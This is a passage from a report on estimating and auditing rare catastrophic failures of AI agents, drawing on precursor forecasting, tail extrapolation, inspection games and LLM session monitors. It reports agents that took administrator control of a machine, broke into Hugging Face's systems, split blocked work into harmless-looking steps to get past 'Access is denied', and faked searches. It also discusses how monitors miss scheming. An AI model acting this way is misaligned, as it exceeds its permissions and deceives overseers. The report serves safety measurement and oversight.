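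A reviewer's confirmation avoids most of these errors, but the reviewer needs access to the session. Differential privacy allows this access because it limits only what leaves the trusted group that holds the data. A provider can publish noisy totals and still send individual alerts to the people who handle incidents, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does. The limit on statistical power then applies to regulators, insurers and the public, who see only the noisy totals. They can learn about a single catastrophe if the provider reports it, but they cannot use the totals to check that it has reported them all.

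## Forecasting rare failures from common ones

A published rate cannot reveal a single catastrophe, but it can measure milder, more frequent problems quite precisely. Such a problem is called a precursor if it seems to share causes with a catastrophic event. If precursors predict catastrophes, their rate could serve as a warning. For the hospital session, a precursor might be any session in which an agent uses a password without permission, even if it does no damage.

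### Heinrich's triangle

The idea of forecasting rare failures from common ones comes from industrial safety. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. The figures form a triangle, with the major injury at the top and the harmless accidents at the bottom. Many safety managers took the triangle to mean that preventing minor accidents would prevent deaths in the same proportion.

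Heinrich's exact ratio has little support. His original records are lost, so nobody can check his figures. In 1969, Frank Bird analyzed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and counted 10 minor injuries for each serious one, compared with Heinrich's 29.

Evidence that common, minor failures predict rare, severe ones is mixed. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more of the less severe injuries were more likely to have a death later. But Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, lower rates of reported accidents went with higher rates of fatal ones. One possible reason is that some workplaces hide minor accidents, so their reported accident rates are low even when the risk of death is high.

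The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, shows how forecasting rare failures from common ones can go wrong. An independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and similar accidents, and preventing those does little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid, as happened at Texas City.

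A precursor predicts catastrophes only if the two share causes and the ratio between them is stable. Suppose agents use passwords without permission in 2,000 sessions a month, and one of those sessions ends in catastrophe. With a good detector, the provider would count about 67 of these precursors a day and could notice a doubling within a day. Noticing a doubling by counting only catastrophes would take nine months.

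Whether reducing the precursor also reduces catastrophes depends on how the provider does it. If it trains the model to ask before using any password, catastrophes will probably become rarer too. If it only locks agents out of test databases that hold nothing valuable, the number of precursors might halve while catastrophes continue at the same rate.

The provider also has to estimate the ratio of catastrophes to precursors, which it can do only after catastrophes have occurred. After a year with 12 catastrophes and 24,000 precursors, the 95% confidence interval would run from one catastrophe per 1,100 precursors to one per 3,900. Checking that the ratio hasn't changed takes just as long.

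### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced the assumed ratio with a measured trend. They tested a model on a small number of queries and forecast how it would behave over a much larger number.

The forecast begins with an estimate of each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. A single response shows only whether the behavior occurred that time. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may still answer it the next time, and repeated sampling can measure that small probability.

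Next, they fit a curve to the riskiest queries, because these often account for much of the total risk. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, shows that under fairly general conditions the top of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. The share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when ψ is large:

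log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Finally, they extend the line to the size of the deployment. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting this score back gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

In a made-up example, the riskiest query in 100 succeeds once in 10^8 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and on the fitted line it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then succeed once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in 10. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no successful attack, but its results could still be used to forecast the risk of one among more queries.

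For the main experiments, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

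Near-failures predicted failures far better than average behavior did in the comparison with a simpler method, which bears directly on Heinrich's idea. The simpler method fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries in the test, so ordinary queries influenced the forecast as much as risky ones. Its forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were typically wrong by a factor of at least 2,000, compared with about six for the method that used only the ten riskiest queries.

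Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without repeated sampling. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts. No test extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to the provider's 10 million monthly sessions would require extrapolating by four.

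A published anomaly rate cannot serve as input to this method. Two models can have the same rate of 0.1% even if one fails on every query with a probability of one in 1,000, while the other always fails on one query in 1,000 and never on the rest. An attacker who finds one of those failing queries can make the second model fail every time. Telling the models apart means rerunning individual queries, which requires their content. A provider that has the content could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, as Jones and colleagues suggest, and watch how close the model is getting to a failure.

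### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, measures problems directly before a model's release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader looks for problems in the replies, and the share with a given problem is the forecast of that problem's rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks real traffic to see whether the forecast was right.

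OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 categories of problem, from invented facts to support for extremism. It reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, no GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

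Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as assuming they would match its predecessor's, and it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release. It came closer in 8 of those 11 categories.

The method cannot forecast catastrophes as rare as the one in the running example. OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, which is 50 times as common as the example's one in 10 million. The limit is higher for misbehavior that nobody has defined in advance, since the audit of GPT-5.4 could rule out only types that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 10 million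 conversations.

OpenAI's figures also show that the rate of one kind of failure can be an unreliable guide to the rate of another. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, harassment rose from 32 to 63 per 100,000 replies, while help with violent crime fell from 35 to 16. Anyone using harassment to forecast help with violent crime would have predicted a rise. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, harassment rose by only 13%, but extremist content became more than five times as common, although it was still very rare.

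Agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an untested agent repeat the hospital's backup job on live systems could cause the deletion the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, an AI judge comparing a simulated session with a real one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

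### A test with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. They then compared how often 19 problems occurred in these replies and in real traffic.

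Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A single case in the sample corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but by the rule of three, a problem needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at all. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little of the work that agents now do.

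Sheahan and Carroll also examined whether ordinary failures correlate with grave ones. An AI judge scored 15 models from four companies on WildChat conversations. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke deception, sabotage and other serious misbehavior. The two sets of scores ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

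This could mean that models with fewer everyday failures also have fewer dangerous ones. But Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday failures, such as inventing facts or giving in to users too easily. In that case, both rankings would measure the same common problems. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is correct. Even if the first is correct, a ranking doesn't give the ratio that a forecast needs.

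### Making rare outputs common

Some researchers avoid extrapolation by making a rare output more frequent and then correcting for the change. In importance sampling, they draw responses from an altered model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model produces a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of a case.

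To estimate the risk of rare harmful answers, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered five open models by shifting their internal activity toward unsafe answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely response to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 responses per request. Harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to risk in deployment.

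If an altered model fails in only some of the ways the original can, its estimate will usually be too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by retraining the model to make the event more likely while limiting how far it moves from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could check. For the rarest events, they needed only 128 samples per estimate from the retrained GPT-2, but the estimates could still be off by a factor of about 16.

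Other methods leave the model unchanged and choose where to concentrate the sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause many responses partway through, copy those that seem to be heading toward a harmful answer, and drop some of the others. They divide the probability among the copies, so choosing badly makes the final estimate noisier but still correct on average.

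The closest relative of Heinrich's triangle is RARETRAP. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 artificial prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. Varying the prompts behind those responses gave a new group, in which the longest tenth had at least 1,719. In the next group the longest tenth had at least 8,118, and in the last, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is:

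0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ one in 3,000

Each level is a precursor of the next, but the researchers measured the ratios instead of assuming them. The method needs a scale on which responses can get gradually closer to the event. Length is one such scale, but it is harder to define partial progress toward an event like deleting a hospital's records.

The result also depends on the artificial prompts. Generating them with a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

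Estimating lower probabilities introduces other errors. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that some methods put the probability of the rarest events at exactly zero, while another tends to overestimate it. The paper suggests that overestimates may be preferable when checking for catastrophic risk.

So far, researchers have reached the lowest probabilities only with small models and mostly harmless events:

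| Study | Event | Models | Rarest probability, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answer to a given request | Five open models | 1 in 10,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Extremely long or repetitive response | Ten open models; GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length only | 1 in 4,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu | One particular next token | Models with one, two or four layers | 1 in 1 billion |
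| Yang and colleagues | Outputs with particular tokens or properties | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | 1 in 1 billion |

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, to within about 1%, on tests that models have almost mastered. None of this work estimates how often a current agent would cause a catastrophe in real use.

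### A precursor that rose before an incident

In the training review described earlier, OpenAI also looked for out-of-bounds probing, meaning attempts to find and exploit parts of the computer system that the task did not call for. Such probing was a precursor to the Hugging Face incident, and its rate rose beforehand over the part of one training run that OpenAI plotted.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a specific "updated" time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a reward for completing the task, which made similar behavior more likely.

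Training rewarded agents for getting past obstacles by unauthorized means, and the agents in the incident broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test. This is good evidence that the rise in probing and the break-in had a shared cause. The rise in probing could have warned OpenAI that something was going wrong.

Turning that warning into a forecast would have been much harder. Before the first serious break-in, OpenAI had no observed ratio of break-ins to probing. The ratio would also have depended on the task. The cybersecurity test behind the incident had 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Impossible tasks led agents to go further out of bounds, so a forecast based on solvable tasks would have been too low.

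### Where these forecasts fail

Some failures, such as the deletions caused by the misleading backup update, have no milder form and no precursor in earlier sessions. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so nobody could have predicted it from trends in the previous model's traffic. An audit of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have found it before release.

Severity can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the share of incidents destroying more than x records is x^(−α), and the true α is 1. One incident in 10 then destroys more than 10 records, and one in 10,000 destroys more than 10,000. After 100 incidents, the provider's 95% confidence interval for α would typically be about 0.8 to 1.2, so its forecast for losses above 10,000 records could be anywhere from one incident in 1,600 to one in 63,000. This 40-fold range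 assumes that the same formula holds for losses far larger than any the provider has seen.

Conditions change between measurement and use. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for a deployment whose queries differ from the test queries, and they note that attackers adapt to each model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that giving a model ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure during the same cybersecurity test. A ratio measured in one setting could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 in the other.

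Precursors also look more convincing in hindsight. OpenAI measured probing because it already knew that agents had broken out, and it had improved its search for that kind of behavior after the incident. If investigators examine 200 measurements after a catastrophe, and each had a 5% chance of rising beforehand by luck, they should expect to find about 10 that did.

The remedy is to choose the precursor and write down the forecast before seeing the outcome. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, registering its categories and scoring rules before release. It revised the forecasts after release but before looking at the results. With those revised forecasts, the simulation beat OpenAI's older test in 8 of 9 categories. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the older test look worse than it was, which reduced the count to 6 of 9.

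## When someone gains from keeping the rate normal

Writing down a forecast in advance protects researchers from hindsight bias, but someone who benefits from a normal-looking rate and can influence the published figure can still mislead readers.

The provider has the most influence over the rate because it controls every step of the count. It also has a reason to keep the rate normal, since a rise could drive away customers or bring in regulators. A user who misuses the system wants to avoid being flagged but doesn't need to influence the total, since a few extra flags barely change it. Some AI systems behave differently when they recognize a test, so a rate measured in tests may be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

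A provider can lower its anomaly rate without changing how its model behaves. If it stops counting the use of a password on a test database as unauthorized access, and this removes 2,000 flags, the rate falls from 0.1% to 0.08%. Raising the score needed to trigger a flag or counting each subagent as a separate session also lowers the rate. Any of these decisions may be justified, but readers can't tell from the published rate.

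### Hospital waiting times and crime figures

The best evidence of how organizations respond to such incentives comes from older statistics. In 2001, the British government began publishing star ratings for public health care organizations in England, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of organizations that did badly risked being publicly shamed and fired. Reported performance improved greatly. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 16% of patients on the list in Wales, which had no star ratings.

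*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) presents evidence that some of this improvement was not real. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but the share of calls they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. In a third of the services, investigators found that staff had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, where accurate ones would have shown a gradual decline.

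Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some brought in extra staff and canceled operations during the weeks when the government measured their performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until the department was confident of meeting the target. Officially, 96% of patients were dealt with in time in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been.

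Nine hospital trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and five cases came to light only after outside pressure. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Bevan and Hood could not estimate how common manipulation was overall, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations had done it. But real improvement can happen alongside manipulation. Besley and Bevan of the London School of Economics compared England with Wales and found that public shaming shortened English waiting times, although hospitals at first shuffled patients to meet particular targets, which raised the average wait.

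The closest parallel to a catastrophic event in Bevan and Hood's paper is the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998, or about nine a year. He seems to have been able to stop when he had reason to think he was suspected. Bevan and Hood point out that his murders would not have lowered his organization's star rating, because the rating gave little or no weight to such deaths.

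A dispute over crime figures in Washington, D.C., also involves reclassification. In December 2025, Republican congressional staff accused the city's police chief of undermining the accuracy of crime data. Their report, the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), was based on interviews with eight police commanders. According to Police1, one alleged method was to move shootings without injuries from "assault with a dangerous weapon" to "endangerment with a firearm," a category left out of the public crime database.

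The Associated Press (2025) reported that a separate investigation by the U.S. Attorney's office also found a significant number of misclassified reports, but neither investigation found grounds for criminal charges. House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* replied that a leaked draft from the U.S. Attorney identified only six misclassified endangerment cases. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee cited reports that several police officials had received termination notices over the manipulation. The evidence is therefore stronger for misclassification in general than for the endangerment method. Investigators had to examine individual police reports to find either, because the published crime rate would look the same whether crime had fallen or officers had relabeled it.

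### Adding months together

An inspector who receives only monthly totals can still detect some manipulation. Suppose an alarm goes off when the count exceeds 10,200, which is two standard deviations above the expected 10,000 flags. A provider that sees the count before publishing it could reclassify just enough flags to report 10,200 every month. No single month would raise an alarm, but the inspector could notice that the total was 200 above the expected count every time.

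Over a year, those months add up to 2,400 extra flags. The expected total is 120,000, with a standard deviation of √120,000, or about 346. The excess is nearly seven standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce. The monthly totals would also be suspiciously similar, since unmanipulated counts would vary by about 100 from month to month.

If nobody adjusts the totals and the extra flags simply arrive on average, the two tests compare like this:

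| Extra flags | Chance of an alarm in a given month | Chance of an alarm on the year's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 50 a month | 7% | 39% |
| 100 a month | 16% | 93% |
| 200 a month | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| One grave event in the year | 2.3% | 2.3% |

A yearly test has to wait for the end of the year. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, updates a running score every month instead. If x is this month's count, and the provider wants to detect an increase of 100 flags a month, the score is:

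new score = max(0, old score + x − 10,000 − 50)

Subtracting 50, half the increase of interest, makes the score drift back toward zero in normal months. If the alarm goes off above 400, three months at 10,200 flags will trigger it, because the score rises to 150, 300 and then 450. An average increase of 100 flags takes about eight months to detect, with one false alarm every 28 years or so. Testing each month separately, with equally rare false alarms, would take about 25 months. *XCHART Statement*, in SAS's statistical software manual, likewise describes CUSUM charts as more efficient for changes of between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations.

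The score never goes below zero, so a provider can't use a run of good months to offset later bad ones. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives this reason for the rule. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) also recommend cumulative monitoring over annual reviews for rare medical harms.

The surgical version scores each patient. If p is the patient's expected probability of death, and the test looks for odds of death R times as high, the score changes by:

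log(R / (1 − p + Rp)) after a death, and log(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) after a survival

In the running example, with a perfect detector and R = 2, a catastrophe adds 0.69 to the score and each clean session subtracts one ten-millionth. A clean month therefore subtracts 1, which more than cancels the increase from one catastrophe. If catastrophes became twice as common, the score would rise by about 0.39 a month on average and the test would eventually detect the change, but a single catastrophe raises the score only once.

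Errors in the baseline also add up in cumulative tests. If a classifier update raised the false-positive rate by 3% for a whole year, it would add 3,600 flags, more than the 2,400 in the example. A provider could therefore blame a real increase on a classifier update, and no one could disprove this from the totals alone.

If the inspector updates the baseline every month, a gradual increase can go unnoticed. When flags rise by 50 a month, each increase is only about a third of a standard deviation, but after a year the monthly count is 600 higher. The inspector therefore needs a fixed baseline as well as a recent one.

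### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and inspectors have to check that nobody removes any for a bomb. They compare what the records say should be in the plant with what is actually there:

material unaccounted for = starting inventory + inputs − removals − final inventory

Plants have material unaccounted for even when nobody has taken any, because measurements are imprecise and plutonium powder sticks to equipment. The amount that concerns inspectors is called a significant quantity. It is roughly enough to make a nuclear explosive, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

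The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes two ways of taking this much. In an abrupt diversion, someone removes a significant quantity in a single action. In a protracted diversion, someone takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period. The agency aims to detect an abrupt diversion of plutonium within a month and a protracted one within a year of its start, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014).

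In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT calculated whether this was possible at a large plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula for the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect:

E = 3.29 × relative measurement uncertainty × plutonium throughput

The factor 3.29 combines a 5% false-alarm rate with a 95% chance of detection, so E is a detection limit like the one for flags, but with higher power. Miller considered a plant that processes 800 metric tons of used fuel a year. His result implies that this fuel would contain about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium. With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, or 75 kilograms, E is 246 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. By the same formula, taking enough for one bomb would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

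Inspectors, too, can weaken a standard that is hard to meet. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet its detection goal and for a time adopted a weaker one, based on what its measurements could achieve.

Miller showed that weekly accounting could detect the abrupt loss of 8 kilograms. The plant would process about 144 kilograms of plutonium a week, so a 1% error would be about 1.4 kilograms and the detection limit would be under 5 kilograms. But weekly inventories are impractical because measuring a large plant's inventory takes about a week. Weekly accounting could also miss a protracted diversion of 8 kilograms over a year. Even if each week's errors were independent and inventory measurements were perfect, the detection limit for the year would be about 34 kilograms.

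By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator believed it was stuck inside the equipment, but the IAEA could not rule out a diversion and wanted the equipment cut open. The operator agreed only after an American advocacy group made the dispute public. After two years and $100 million of cleaning and replacing equipment, it reported that the discrepancy had fallen below 10 kilograms.

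Because accounting can't detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium, inspectors also watch for the removal itself. They put seals on tanks of liquid plutonium to reveal unauthorized withdrawals, and point cameras at the pools that hold used fuel. A broken seal is evidence no matter how much plutonium passes through the plant. For an AI provider, the closest equivalent would be a tamper-evident record of every classifier result, written as each session ends.

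Inspectors also make random visits at short notice, because an operator who knows the date can prepare. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing missing fuel with dummies. Kuperman and colleagues note, however, that seals and cameras cannot cover all the pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant, and they argue that making inspections less predictable should not mean doing less to improve accounting.

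### Why random inspection changes the incentives

Ordinary statistical tests assume that the data don't depend on how the inspector will test them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation. Each side chooses its best strategy given what the other is likely to do.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on public transport as an example. If inspectors never check, nobody has a reason to pay, and if they check everyone, the checks cost too much. A passenger who cares only about money is indifferent between paying and not paying when:

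probability of a check = fare / fine

If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, inspectors need to check slightly more than one passenger in 20 to make buying a ticket the better choice. Munich's checks roughly matched this formula, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, partly because regular fare dodgers recognized them.

For treaties and similar agreements, Avenhaus uses a more general condition. Let d be what the inspected party gains from an undetected violation and b what it loses if caught. If there are no false alarms, it will comply when:

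probability of detection > d / (b + d)

If hiding a serious incident would save the provider $1 million if it succeeded and cost it $9 million if it were caught, the probability of detection has to be above 10% to deter the provider. An auditor therefore doesn't have to check everything, as long as the provider can't predict what the auditor will check and the penalty is large enough.

The timing of audits matters too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. With one visit in 12 months, and a penalty equal to the gain from an undetected violation, the best plan is to visit in the first month with probability 1/13. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/12 in the second month, 1/11 in the third, and so on. The visit is therefore equally likely to fall in each of the first 11 months,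 and an inspector who still has it in the last month uses it then.

Inspectors do better if they can commit to such a plan in advance. In von Stengel's model, the inspected party then obeys the rules as long as a visit remains, but can break them without risk after the last one. If a provider knows it will have one audit a year and the auditor comes in March, it can break the rules without risk for the rest of the year. The auditor should therefore keep some chance of another visit.

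### Designing an audit

An audit of anomaly rates would first need fixed definitions. If the provider changes what counts as a flag, it could publish figures under both the old and new definitions for several months. The provider should also account for every session, including any that no classifier scanned, such as those on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Someone other than the provider should do some of the counting. An auditor could check the number of sessions against billing records, but would need to know how those records relate to the provider's definition of a session. The patient surveys in England provided a similar check on waiting times. The independent counter must not gain from a low figure either. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet officials who supervised factories had a stake in the same production figures as the managers, so they tolerated or even encouraged manipulation.

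The auditor should choose sessions secretly and at random, after the provider has handed over a fixed record of its classifications. Suppose the provider has downgraded 200 of the month's 10,000 flagged sessions from grave to mild, which leaves the total number of flags unchanged. An auditor who reads 150 of the flagged sessions has a 95% chance of finding at least one that was downgraded. The audit rate and the penalties can be public, since knowing them deters the provider.

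This audit needs access to content, which may require the customer's permission under the newer privacy arrangements. It is also much better at catching repeated lying than a single lie. If the provider has downgraded only the hospital session, a sample of 150 has a 1.5% chance of including it. By Avenhaus's condition, the penalty would then have to be more than 65 times the gain to deter the provider.

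Using several measures helps if they are hard to manipulate all at once. Publishing counts for neighboring categories would show whether a fall in one coincides with a rise in another. But three rates calculated from one classifier's results could all be wrong for the same reason. LSE's *Improving public services*, which summarizes Bevan's research, concludes that targets with penalties can work when they measure the important aspects of performance accurately and are hard to manipulate.

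For a single catastrophe, the most useful second measure may be a record that someone else keeps. Nuclear accountants compare the amount of material recorded as leaving one site with the amount measured on arrival at another. In 2005, such a comparison gave the first sign of a leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England, where about 190 kilograms of plutonium had escaped from a broken pipe inside the plant. The leak had gone unnoticed for eight months, but several of the plant's safety indicators were malfunctioning and had given no warning at all. In the running example, the hospital knows that its records are gone. If customers can report incidents directly to the auditor, the provider can't hide the deletion by changing its own count.

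## Reading every session

The hospital can report its missing records only after someone there notices they are gone. If an AI model read every session, the provider might learn of the deletion within the hour, and would also know what the customer had asked for and how the agent got the password. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers now commonly use a language model to monitor an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

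### What the monitor receives and reports

OpenAI uses a monitor of this kind on the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the version running that March used GPT-5.4 Thinking. It received the whole session, including the user's and developer's messages, the agent's replies and chain of thought, and every tool call with its result. It looked for behavior that went against the user's intentions or broke OpenAI's security and compliance rules.

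Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, the monitor categorized any problem, rated its severity, and alerted investigators. People saw only the sessions that looked problematic.

Reading the whole session helps when no single step looks wrong. In one case, an agent received the error "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction, dividing some of the work into steps that each looked harmless. It eventually switched to a method that followed the rules. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them. A count of flags would not have shown the cause or the remedy. After the rewrite, similar cases became less frequent but did not stop.

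In the running example, a monitor like this could distinguish the hospital session from a security exercise if the customer's messages mentioned the exercise. But a review after the session ends would be too late to save the records. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has an earlier check called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need elevated permissions before they run. Auto-review can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. This could prevent the deletion if the software flagged it as needing elevated permissions.

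### No alerts at the highest level

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehavior such as coherent scheming, where an AI system deliberately pursues a hidden goal.

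If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 30,000 sessions, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read them all. Even if every alert was wrong, the monitor's false-positive rate at that level was no more than one in 30,000.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is harder to interpret because it depends on recall. Adjusting the rule of three for recall, as before, gives these 95% upper bounds:

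| Recall for the gravest cases | Upper bound on their rate | Cases expected in 30 million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 6 |
| 20% | 1 in 2 million | 15 |
| 5% | 1 in 500,000 | 60 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |

If the monitor read 90 million sessions, the upper bounds would be three times lower, but the last column would not change. With 5% recall, there could still have been 60 grave cases that nobody noticed, however many sessions the monitor read.

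Nobody knows which row applies. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. It did find that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. If there were 30 such reports, this would show with 95% confidence that recall was above 90%, but only for misbehavior that employees notice, and a scheming agent would try to keep them from noticing.

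The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage changes to code. OpenAI cautioned that the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups. In 30 million sessions, that could be up to 30,000. If those sessions were no riskier than the rest, they would account for at most one in every thousand catastrophes and would hardly matter. But if they were 1,000 times as likely to end in catastrophe, the uncovered 0.1% would account for about half of all catastrophes, and the count of zero would not include any of them.

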